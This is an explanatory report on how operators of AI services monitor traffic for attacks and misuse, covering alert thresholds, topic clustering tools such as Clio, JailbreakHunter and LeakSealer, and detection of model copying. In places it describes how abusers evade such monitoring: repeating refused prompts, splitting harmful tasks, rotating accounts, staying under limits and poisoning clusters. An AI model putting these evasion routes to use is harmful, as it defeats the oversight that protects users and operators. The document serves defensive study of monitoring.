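# Usage-pattern analysis and low alert thresholds for detecting misuse of and attacks on AI services

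## What the operator of an AI service can see, and what an alert is

An AI service is a model that people or programs use over a network, through a chat page or a programming interface. Its operator is the organisation that runs the service and can see its traffic, whether or not it built the model. Operators watch the traffic for attacks on the service and for misuse by their own customers. One method is usage-pattern analysis, which means studying many requests together, by topic, account or time, to find patterns that no single request shows. Some operators also set low alert thresholds, so that their systems warn staff even on weak evidence. The staff accept more false alarms because the first signs of a new attack are faint.

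An imaginary AI service handles a million sessions in one day, a session being one user's run of requests on one occasion. A hundred of them are harmful. In some, a fraud ring drafts letters to pensioners, in others, someone tries to get the model to drop its rules, and in a few, a script collects answers in order to copy the model. The other 999,900 involve homework, code, recipes and spreadsheets. If a reviewer needed one minute per session, reading them all would take more than 2,000 eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to pick out the sessions for a person to review, and it can use only what the service records.

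### What a service can record about one request

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has built an assistant on a rented model, and a user asks the assistant to check an invoice. The model company receives the request with an account key, a time and a network address. The key identifies only the firm's account, which may serve thousands of people. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, therefore recommends that business customers attach a "safety identifier" to every request. This is a stable code for the end user, which the customer makes by scrambling an email address or user name to avoid sending personal information. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a customer does not send these codes, suspicious activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily.

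Next comes the prompt, which contains the user's words, the earlier conversation and usually some standing instructions from the bookkeeping firm. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a program that calls a model can record. The list includes the conversation's ID, the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) going in and coming out, the reason the model stopped, and the type of any error. The text of the prompt and the answer is recorded only if somebody switches that option on, since it is likely to contain personal data. A log that follows the defaults can therefore show the size and timing of a conversation without its content.

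An operator can also use safety classifiers, which are programs that judge whether a text belongs to some category of harm. Microsoft runs them on both prompts and answers in its Azure OpenAI service and assigns a severity level to what they find.

Many services now run tools as well as answer questions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages of a typical request. The user submits a prompt. The application looks up which tools are available and sends everything to the model, which returns a plan. The application then runs the tools, builds a new prompt from the results, obtains the final answer and delivers it. In the invoice example, the model might fetch the supplier's earlier invoices and call a tool that prepares a payment. The operator can record which documents the model received, which tool it called,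 with what instructions, on whose authority, and whether a person approved the step.

Each request ends in an answer or a refusal. Refusals are worth logging because, although a single one means little, Zhang and colleagues list repeated attempts to get around them as a form of misuse.

No single company sees everything. The bookkeeping firm knows its users but can compare them only with its own traffic, while the model company sees traffic from many firms but has, at best, a code for each person. Privacy terms can further limit what is visible. On Azure, for example, Microsoft lets approved customers turn off the storage of prompts for human review.

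### Attacks and misuse

In an attack, somebody tries to make the service do what its operator built it not to do, to take something from it, or to wear it out. Four kinds come up again and again:

- Jailbreaking is getting a model past its safeguards; Microsoft (2024) defines a jailbreak as a technique that can make those safeguards fail.
- Prompt injection is slipping instructions into text that the model processes, such as a message, a web page or an email, so that they displace the intended ones.
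- Copying the model means putting enough questions to it that the answers suffice to build an imitation.
- Running up the bill means sending requests in order to use up the operator's computing power or money.

Misuse is use of a working service for a purpose that its rules forbid:

- Fraud, for instance having the model write scam messages or false documents.
- Hacking, where the model helps somebody break into other people's computers.
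- Propaganda, where it turns out political messages in bulk for invented authors.

Misuse and attacks overlap in practice. A person who wants scam letters may jailbreak the model first, and Microsoft's monitoring on Azure treats recurring jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent, which raises the customer's abuse score. A valid login doesn't rule out an attack. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide that predates today's chatbots, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's programming interface.

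The distinction between attacks and misuse still affects where an operator should look. Attacks often leave a trace in the model's behaviour, such as a tool call that nobody requested or an answer that the model should have refused. In misuse, every answer may be one that the service properly gives to other people, such as a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, which is fraudulent only if the invoice is false.

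### Events, alerts and incidents

Security staff distinguish events from incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a prompt. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. Because the definition includes acceptable-use policies, a paying customer who writes scam letters can cause an incident, just as an intruder can.

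An alert is a notice that monitoring software sends to staff, or to another program, when one or more events suggest there may be an incident. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider known false positives before declaring an incident, and to declare one when the activity meets criteria the organisation has defined. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate before deciding whether an incident has occurred.

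In practice an alert is a short record. Those that OpenAI offers to developers contain an ID, a time, a type, the model, the request concerned, a reason, and a note of whether the service registered a block on the request. (These particular alerts concern actions by AI agents that the user may not have intended, and have nothing to do with customers' misuse.)

Most alerts are based on a score, the number that a detector gives a request, session or account to express how suspicious it looks. The alert threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free tool that developers can use to check text and images for harmful content. For each text, the tool returns a separate score for each of a list of harms, including harassment, self-harm and violence. It also returns a yes-or-no field called "flagged", which depends on where somebody has set the threshold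 for those scores.

Scores for whole accounts use more information. Microsoft's abuse monitoring takes into account how often its classifiers found harmful content in a customer's traffic, how severe that content was, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. A score can also be a simple count. One sample rule from Microsoft calls for an alert on three or more prompt injection attempts within ten minutes from a similar network address. But the query printed below the rule counts attempts per day, which makes three much easier to reach. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the window as well as the number of attempts.

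Crossing a threshold can lead to restricted access as well as an alert to staff. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels receives errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI may also limit access to its cybersecurity models while it reviews the activity. It says legitimate security research will occasionally trigger the checks because it is still calibrating them.

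### Counting right and wrong alerts

Each session is either harmful or harmless, and the system either raises an alert on it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose that on the day with a million sessions, the system raised 1,000 alerts, and 80 of them were on harmful sessions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful session | Hit: 80 | Missed attack: 20 | 100 |
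| Harmless session | False alarm: 920 | Correct silence: 998,980 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

("Missed attack" here includes misuse that went unnoticed.) Four rates follow from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alert: 80 / 100, or 80%. Papers on machine learning usually call it recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert: 920 / 999,900, or about 0.09%.
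- Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be harmful cases: 80 / 1,000, or 8%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before any detector has looked: 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions that set off an alert) with precision (the share of alerts that are correct). Even if fewer than one harmless session in a thousand sets off an alert, 92 of every 100 alerts can be false, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one. Lowering the threshold causes more sessions of both kinds to set off alerts.

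A real operator cannot fill in all of this table. Reviewing the alerts gives the first column, so precision is fairly easy to measure. But the 20 missed attacks are among 999,000 silent sessions and look like the rest. To estimate the hit rate, the operator has to read a sample of silent sessions or stage harmful ones as a test. With a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain one harmful session on average, and a sample of silent sessions would contain fewer, because some harmful sessions have already raised an alert. Marshall and colleagues told designers in 2019 to ask what a false positive would look like in their system and what a false negative would do, and the second question is harder to answer from a log.

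### What OWASP asks operators to log and correlate

The OWASP AI Exchange is a public guide to AI security from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. OWASP's *Input threats* includes a measure called "Monitor use", in which operators observe, log and correlate data on who used the model and when, its inputs and outputs, and how the system behaved. The aim is to catch trouble as it happens and to let investigators reconstruct it afterwards.

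Correlating means linking signals that other safeguards produce separately. For example, a user hits the limit on requests per minute, an input check finds an odd prompt, and an output filter blocks an answer. Each of these may be innocent, but they are more suspicious together if they share a session ID. For this reason, OWASP wants identifiers that link requests to sessions and users, and linked records across agents that work on the same task. It also wants a record of changes to the service, such as a new model version or an altered detector. Without one, staff could easily mistake a jump in refusals after an update for a wave of attacks.

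For agents, which act through tools, the list also includes each tool call with its target and its approval, everything the agent writes to its long-term memory, and the agent's stated plan, so that software can compare the plan with what the agent did. OWASP cautions that stated plans are model output and may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Logs of agents' actions should be stored where the agents cannot alter them. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, so the record has to tie each answer to its prompt, the model version and the settings.

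When the combined signals trigger an alert, OWASP recommends that it include an ID, the time, the type of threat, the source, the severity, the request and answer in context, and a description of the behaviour. It also suggests adding advice on what to do next. Rules then sort cases into those that need no action, those that software can handle by slowing or blocking the user, and those that a person must handle. Logging alone may be enough when confidence is low or the possible harm is negligible. OWASP advises operators to revisit the thresholds as risks change, weighing accuracy against usability and against alert fatigue, the tendency of reviewers to pay less attention to alerts when most are false. This is all advice on good practice, and OWASP gives no figures on how many attacks such monitoring catches. It says the value of monitoring depends on complete logs and on the operator's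 ability to connect them.

According to OWASP, the largest difference from ordinary software monitoring is that the operator must look at the meaning of inputs and outputs as well as at system events. Traffic counts still help against attacks that need many requests. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 requests takes about a week at one request a minute, which gives staff time to notice. But a prompt injection may need only one request, of ordinary length and at an ordinary hour, so traffic counts won't reveal it. The evidence is in the text, which contains an instruction where the application expected data. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that conventional programs tend to fail with explicit symptoms, whereas threats to language models cause failures that depend on context and that fixed signatures miss.

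The meaning of a request doesn't always reveal misuse either. A request to find the weak points of a login page reads the same whether a hired tester or a thief wrote it, and the difference may appear only in what else the account has asked, or in what other accounts are asking that week. The operator therefore has to work out what many requests together can show that no single request does, and how weak a sign should be enough to raise an alert.

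## Grouping prompts by topic to learn how a service is used

Most safeguards work well only on problems that somebody anticipated. Before a model's release, testers try the attacks they know or can imagine. After release, filters compare each prompt with predefined categories of harm. To find unexpected uses, an operator can use software to sort a large sample of conversations by topic, and staff can look through the topics to see what people are doing. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post, calls the search for anticipated problems "top-down" and this approach "bottom-up".

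The best documented system for bottom-up analysis is Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". In the research paper *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) give two reasons besides volume why staff should not simply read the conversations: many are private, and some would distress the reader. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, Anthropic hoped other companies would use the approach as an early warning system for new harms.

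### From conversations to short summaries

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it has anything to do with US politics.

A model then extracts several attributes of each conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A simple program can count the turns, but a language model has to identify the user's language and request, and rate how concerning the conversation is from 1 to 5. In 2024 Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for this step. Anthropic instructed it to describe the user's request in at most two sentences of English, leave out names and other personal details, and assume neither good nor bad faith. It also told the model to describe harmful requests specifically, because vague descriptions are of little use for monitoring.

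How conversations are grouped depends on what the analyst asks the model to summarise. Summaries of each conversation's topic produce groups that share a subject, while summaries of the user's prompting style produce groups that share a way of writing prompts. An analyst who asks only about topics could therefore miss a jailbreak that many people use on different topics.

### How software groups sentences by meaning

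To compare the summaries, a program turns each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The program that does this has learned from a very large number of sentence pairs to give nearby positions to sentences with similar meanings. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers each, but two are enough to show the idea. Here are six invented prompts with invented positions:

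| Prompt | Position |
|---|---|
| A. Remind a customer about an unpaid invoice | (1, 2) |
| B. Ask a client politely to settle a bill | (2, 1) |
| C. List search keywords for a mattress shop | (2, 5) |
| D. Suggest search terms for a page about beds | (3, 4) |
| E. Find the bug in this Python loop | (8, 1) |
| F. Explain why my script crashes | (9, 2) |

A and B are close together although the only word they share is "a". A search for matching words would not connect them.

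Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. Suppose k is 3. The program places three provisional centres, say on A, B and E, and then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each prompt to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average position of the prompts assigned to it.

In the first round, C and D are slightly closer to A than to B, so the clusters are {A, C, D}, {B} and {E, F}. The centre that started on A moves to about (2, 3.7), the average of A, C and D. In the second round, A is 1.9 units from that centre but 1.4 from the one on B, so it joins B. The clusters are now invoices (A and B), search keywords (C and D) and code (E and F). A third round changes nothing, so the program stops.

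If k is set to 2 and the centres start on A and E, the first cluster instead contains A, B, C and D, as general office work, and the second contains E and F. If C and D were the beginning of a spam campaign, an analyst would see only "business writing". Clio uses many thousands of clusters on large samples so that small topics have a chance to appear separately. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster.

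Real conversations rarely fall into groups this neat. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuous range of types, which k-means divides into neighbourhoods. They tried other clustering methods and found k-means worked "surprisingly well".

### Names, levels and a map

At this point a cluster is only a set of positions, so Clio uses a larger model to describe what its members have in common. The model receives 50 summaries chosen at random from the cluster, along with 50 from just outside it to help it describe what distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. For C and D, the name "Generate search keywords for bed and mattress shops" would be much more useful to an investigator than "Help with marketing".

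Thousands of cluster names are hard to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, since the whole list may be too long for the model to process at once. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse.

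The target number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level. With n_base clusters at the bottom, n_top categories at the top and L levels in all, the factor is

(n_top / n_base)^(1 / (L − 1)).

For 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio of each level's size to that of the level below is (10 / 1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

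Analysts can explore the result as a tree or as a map. For the map, another program reduces the 768 numbers to two, which set each conversation's position on the screen. An analyst can zoom in from a broad area such as writing to a single cluster, and colour the clusters by language, size, growth or the rate at which safety filters flagged them. Growth is particularly useful for spotting a new attack, which may still be small when it starts to spread. For ordinary research, Clio hides small clusters and the conversations behind them to protect privacy, but in safety investigations authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts involved.

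### How accurately Clio sorts conversations

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without being given their categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

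Clio was less accurate on harmful topics, which matter most for detecting misuse. It was 84% accurate on a second set of 19,488 invented chats, which covered 18 categories such as drug manufacture and academic cheating. Tamkin and colleagues think that Claude's tendency to avoid such topics probably explains part of the drop, and that it also made the invented chats worse. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

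Staff also checked the steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations where the model left out one of several topics. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

These are good results for sorting, but they do not show how much misuse an analyst would find. In the main test, Clio matched its clusters to the correct list of 20 categories, which an analyst looking for unknown uses would not have. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered technical troubleshooting. The paper does not report a hit rate for real abuse.

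The estimated cost of processing 100,000 conversations was $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Of that, $45 was for reading and summarising them with the small model. At the same prices, an operator could process a million sessions for about $490, so the main limit would be the time people have to examine the clusters.

### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

In late September 2024, Anthropic's staff found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. A shop owner might reasonably make any one of these requests, and no single conversation broke the rules. But when staff investigated the accounts, they found an automated network producing spam pages written to rank highly in search results. Anthropic removed the network.

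Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play. Many accounts had used the same complicated prompt structure to get Claude to take part. Anthropic's rules forbid explicit content, but the company generally does not close an account over one violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together.

In another case, Clio showed a large amount of suspicious traffic from several accounts. Their owners were reselling access to Claude without permission, and Anthropic removed those accounts too.

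Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these attempts would have evaded simpler tools that look for matching text. Grouping by meaning caught them because rewording a request doesn't necessarily change its summary. The cases are good evidence that clustering can uncover coordinated misuse, but they come from Anthropic, which built the tool and doesn't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent.

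### Watching a launch and an election

Clustering is especially helpful when an operator knows little about how people will use a product. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Staff had tested it for known risks but did not expect to have foreseen every risk. After the launch they used Claude to find conversations in which it was operating a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them. They used the results to adjust safeguards and to act against accounts that broke the rules.

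In the months before the US election that November, Anthropic selected conversations even loosely connected to US politics or voting. Many of the resulting clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system and help with academic data analysis. Staff examined others more closely, often by running Clio again and sometimes by reading a limited number of conversations. The exercise was meant to catch unknown harms, but most of the election activity that staff removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

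The company repeated the exercise two years later using the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002%, or about five conversations, contained requests that broke the election rules.

### Rare cases and disguised ones

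Five conversations are unlikely to form their own cluster among 250,000. K-means assigns every conversation to some cluster, however poor the fit, so a single request for help making a poison might end up among chemistry homework. If that cluster has 1,000 conversations and the model that names it reads 50 summaries, there is only a 5% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Even then, the name might not reflect it, because the name is supposed to describe most of the cluster.

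Averaging the concern scores doesn't help much either. If 999 conversations score 1 and one scores 5, the cluster's average is 1.004. Tamkin and colleagues therefore say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A filter that judges each conversation separately is better suited to that, provided someone has anticipated the type of harm.

Users can also disguise what they are doing. A summary describes what the user appears to want, so Clio would group a fraudster's invoice reminders with those of honest bookkeepers. If someone divides a harmful task among several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio, that an outsider can even interfere with the clustering by writing chats that join a chosen cluster and alter its summary.

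For these reasons, staff need to investigate a suspicious cluster before they act on it. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 do not belong there, banning every account involved could punish about 30 people for a topic they never raised. The cluster's name may also be too broad or exaggerate one theme. In 2024 Anthropic took no automatic action based on clusters alone; a small number of authorised staff reviewed the flagged conversations and decided what to do. The absence of a suspicious cluster is also weak evidence that there is no misuse, because errors in any step or deliberate evasion could hide it.

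### Comparing traffic with known jailbreaks

*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented some months before Clio, has a narrower purpose. It finds jailbreak prompts that users have kept to themselves, so that developers can test and repair their models. Like Clio, it embeds conversations and displays them on a map, but it adds 666 jailbreak prompts that researchers had already collected from public sites. A group of successful attacks that lies far from all the known prompts may involve a new method. The colours on the map show how often the model gave a harmful answer in each area, as judged by OpenAI's moderation tool.

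In one trial, a safety researcher selected 399 flagged English conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 from a public collection of a million chats. One small area of the map contained 28 conversations, and in 25 of them the model had given a flagged answer. Many began with similar wording, and the prompt the researcher examined differed from the 666 known jailbreak prompts in a reference collection. The researcher later found that an earlier paper had described this jailbreak.

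Another researcher looked for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content. A filter found 503 of them in WildChat, a public set of chats that researchers gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models. In some, the user sent the same jailbreak again after the refusal, and it worked. An analyst who looked only at single prompts would not have learned that repetition was part of the method.

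Eight of the nine experts who tried JailbreakHunter agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to identify, though two worried that beginners would find it hard to learn. Its main weakness is that it depends on the moderation tool. Both researchers started with conversations that the tool had flagged, so a jailbreak would never have appeared on their maps if the tool missed all of its harmful answers. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss subtle and changing attacks.

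### Sending outliers to a person

*LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) handles unusual conversations differently. It embeds each question together with its answer and clusters the results with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and leaves isolated points outside every cluster. A person reviews these outliers, along with a few representative conversations from each cluster, and labels them safe or malicious. The software then applies the label to the rest of the cluster and uses the labelled data to train a fast classifier for new requests.

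The system also produces a usage map, a report of each cluster's size and keywords. The map might show that people are asking a recipe service to recommend medicines. This may not be an attack, but the operator would probably want to know about it and perhaps change the service.

A lone extreme request is more likely to reach a reviewer in LeakSealer than in Clio, because LeakSealer does not force it into the nearest cluster. But harmless traffic also contains many outliers, and a person has to review each one. Spreading a label from a representative to the rest of its cluster saves a great deal of work, but a wrong label can misclassify the whole cluster.

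Panebianco and colleagues tested how well the labelled clusters separated harmful from harmless conversations in three sets of data. They compared LeakSealer with five language models that judged each conversation directly:

| Data | Conversations | LeakSealer's precision | LeakSealer's hit rate | Best hit rate among the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts to a public chatbot) | 10,166 | 79% | 75% | 58% |
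| OpenAI's moderation examples | 1,680 | 73% | 75% | 95% |
| Leaks of personal data | 1,048 | 68% | 88% | 65% |

So LeakSealer found more of the harmful cases in two of the sets and fewer in the other. Panebianco and colleagues suggest that it needs a large amount of data to work well, but it did best on the smallest set. They report a purity of 0.97 on ToxicChat, meaning that 97% of conversations matched the majority label of their cluster. Putting all the conversations into one cluster would already have given a purity of about 0.92, because about 92% of them were safe.

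Harmful cases are also far more common in such collections than in most real traffic. LeakSealer's figures for ToxicChat imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a day with a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, would produce 75 correct alerts and about 17,000 false alarms.

To keep up with new attacks, an operator would rerun the clustering on recent traffic and send the new outliers and representatives to a reviewer. This takes fewer resources than retraining a large model and seems a sensible way to notice new methods, but Panebianco and colleagues did not test it. They measured how well the trained classifier handled unseen requests by dividing each set at random, so the test requests came from the same pool as the training data. The hit rate was 63% on ToxicChat and 95% on leaks of personal data, but it could be quite different for a new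 kind of attack.

### What operators have built since

Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each used the company's tool to study about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages.

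The pilot showed that the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A badly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and the error is hard to catch when nobody can check the originals. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups practised instead on WildChat, which people use more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories for Claude's traffic. An operator who copies a monitoring question from one service to another could have the same problem.

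Some of the categories contained misuse, although the studies were about collaboration, users' feelings and productivity. One category consisted of requests for guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic passes such findings to the team that enforces its rules, so research unrelated to security can still produce leads.

Other companies have similar systems. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) presents Urania, a Google system that groups conversations with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Annamalai and colleagues mention several more providers but studied Clio because the others had not published enough detail. Most of the public evidence about how operators use clustering therefore comes from Anthropic.

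Anthropic has also added a method for examining individual users more closely than Clio, which covers many users at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method. A model summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then processes hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report with a harm rating and references to typical examples. A reviewer can check the examples before deciding whether the report is right.

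Anthropic developed the method while preparing to launch computer use. A request to click a button on a website might come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm, which produces fake clicks to cheat advertisers. One request isn't enough to tell which, but several hundred from the same user may be. The model is instructed to look for a list of harms and to report any other obviously harmful behaviour. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. The method partly makes up for a weakness of clustering, because it can flag one user's activity even if nobody else is doing the same thing.

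Anthropic's reviewers rated 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough for judging harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on whole users are harder to evaluate because they contain more inference, but proved reliable in practice. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour the researchers had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

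## Attacks that show only across many requests or accounts

In many attacks, as with click farms, each request looks harmless on its own and scores below the alert threshold. An operator who judges requests one at a time therefore never gets an alert, however harmful the requests are together.

### Four patterns that a filter on single requests misses

Some users send many small variations of a prompt that the model has refused. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, a user who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The filter would look excellent in a test on single prompts. But the user's history would contain dozens of refusals of nearly the same request, a pattern few ordinary users have.

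Some users split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user was building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. In another, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get goods past European trade controls. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane on its own.

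People can also spread one campaign over many accounts, as the spammers whom Clio exposed did. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news while staying under the service's limits. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. A French-speaking hacker used stolen access keys, so the attack traffic mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners, and each account as a whole would have looked like that of a mostly normal customer.

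Copying a model requires a large number of answers, none of which has to be forbidden. The questions may be about code, logic or law, and any customer could properly ask them. A provider can detect the copying, if at all, only from the number of questions, how they relate to each other, or where they come from.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are 1.5 times as likely as ordinary users to ask a certain kind of question, such as how a company's login page works. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker only from 0.01% to 0.015%.

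The easiest way to combine several requests is to use odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. Twenty of them multiply the odds by

1.5^20 ≈ 3,325.

The new odds are 3,325 to 9,999, or about 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

| Requests of this kind | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the user is an attacker |
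|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 95% |

The twentieth request is no more suspicious by itself than the first. A 25% chance justifies investigating an account but not closing it, since three out of four users with this history would be innocent. Attackers use many accounts to keep this chance low. If the 20 requests come from 20 accounts and nothing connects them, the operator sees 20 users with a 0.015% chance each.

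In practice 25% is too high, because requests from one person are rarely independent. A security tester hired to check a company's login page may ask 20 questions about login pages in an afternoon. Together they show only that the person is working on a login page, which may be just 1.5 times as likely for an attacker as for a legitimate user. In that extreme case, the chance that the person is an attacker stays at 0.015% however many questions they ask.

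Most users fall somewhere in between. A rough correction from statistics estimates how many independent observations a set of n correlated ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two requests from the same user, among users of the same kind. If r is 0.2, 20 requests are worth only about four. The chance that the user is an attacker is then about 0.05% instead of 25%.

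The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 1.5, which an operator can estimate only from the few attackers it has already caught. If the ratio were 1.3 instead, twenty independent requests would give a chance of about 2%.

Harmless requests count as evidence too. Suppose the same user also sends 20 requests that an attacker is only 0.8 times as likely to send as an ordinary user. The odds then rise by a factor of about 38 instead of 3,325, and the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.4%. An operator who adds up only the suspicious requests will eventually accuse heavy users, because anyone who uses a service enough will send 20 of them. But counting every request gives attackers a reason to mix in ordinary questions.

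### Signals that connect requests

Among other measurements, Zhang and colleagues suggest that software compare the meaning of each new prompt with that of prompts the model has already refused, to catch repeated attempts to get around a refusal.

Another sign is a sudden shift of intent, such as a jump from general questions to running code or reading sensitive data. Software detects this by labeling the purpose of each request. Other users shift gradually. They might start with a creative writing game and move in small steps to requesting a program that the model would have refused to write at the outset. For these cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the safety of every turn and looking for a sustained decline as well as a sudden drop. They also suggest watching for users who repeatedly come close to a usage limit without exceeding it, since they may have found out where the limit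 is.

All these signals have innocent explanations. A student whose history question gets a refusal will probably reword it a few times. Programmers routinely go from asking questions to running code. The bookkeeping firm's invoice assistant sends thousands of nearly identical prompts because its standing instructions never change. Zhang and colleagues propose the signals without testing them, so their paper doesn't show how often each would occur in harmless traffic.

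Their main argument is that filters and other guardrails are necessary but work locally, on individual inputs, outputs or series of actions. A threat that builds up over several stages of an application can pass every local check. This seems right, but a system that connects everything also has many more chances to find coincidences.

### How operators detect model copying

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. This is legitimate if the larger model's owner agrees, but people can also use it to copy a model without permission through its ordinary interface.

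Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to an AI legal adviser and trains a cheaper model on the replies. To detect this, they suggest looking for high request volumes, sudden bursts, and series of questions that each differ from the last by only a word or two. Unusually uniform answers can also be a sign, because they may mean that the user is systematically exploring one narrow area.

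These signals work best when the questions come from one account. In the campaigns that Anthropic describes, they came from hundreds or thousands. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to Chinese AI companies with high confidence. Its figures give the following averages, on the assumption that all the accounts were active throughout:

| Company | Requests in the period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
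|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million on the busiest day | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 in 20 days | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 |

OWASP's example limit of one request a minute allows 1,440 requests a day, so even Alibaba's accounts could have stayed within it on average. Yet the campaign totaled more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

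The Moonshot case is even harder to detect from individual accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The questions therefore came from real users, and neither the content nor the volume of a typical account's requests would have looked odd.

Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access to people who cannot or will not buy it directly. It then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation and act against them together. This matters because banning accounts piecemeal achieves little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities,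 and its systems can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

Repeated text in requests could also connect accounts that share no address or payment card. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer.

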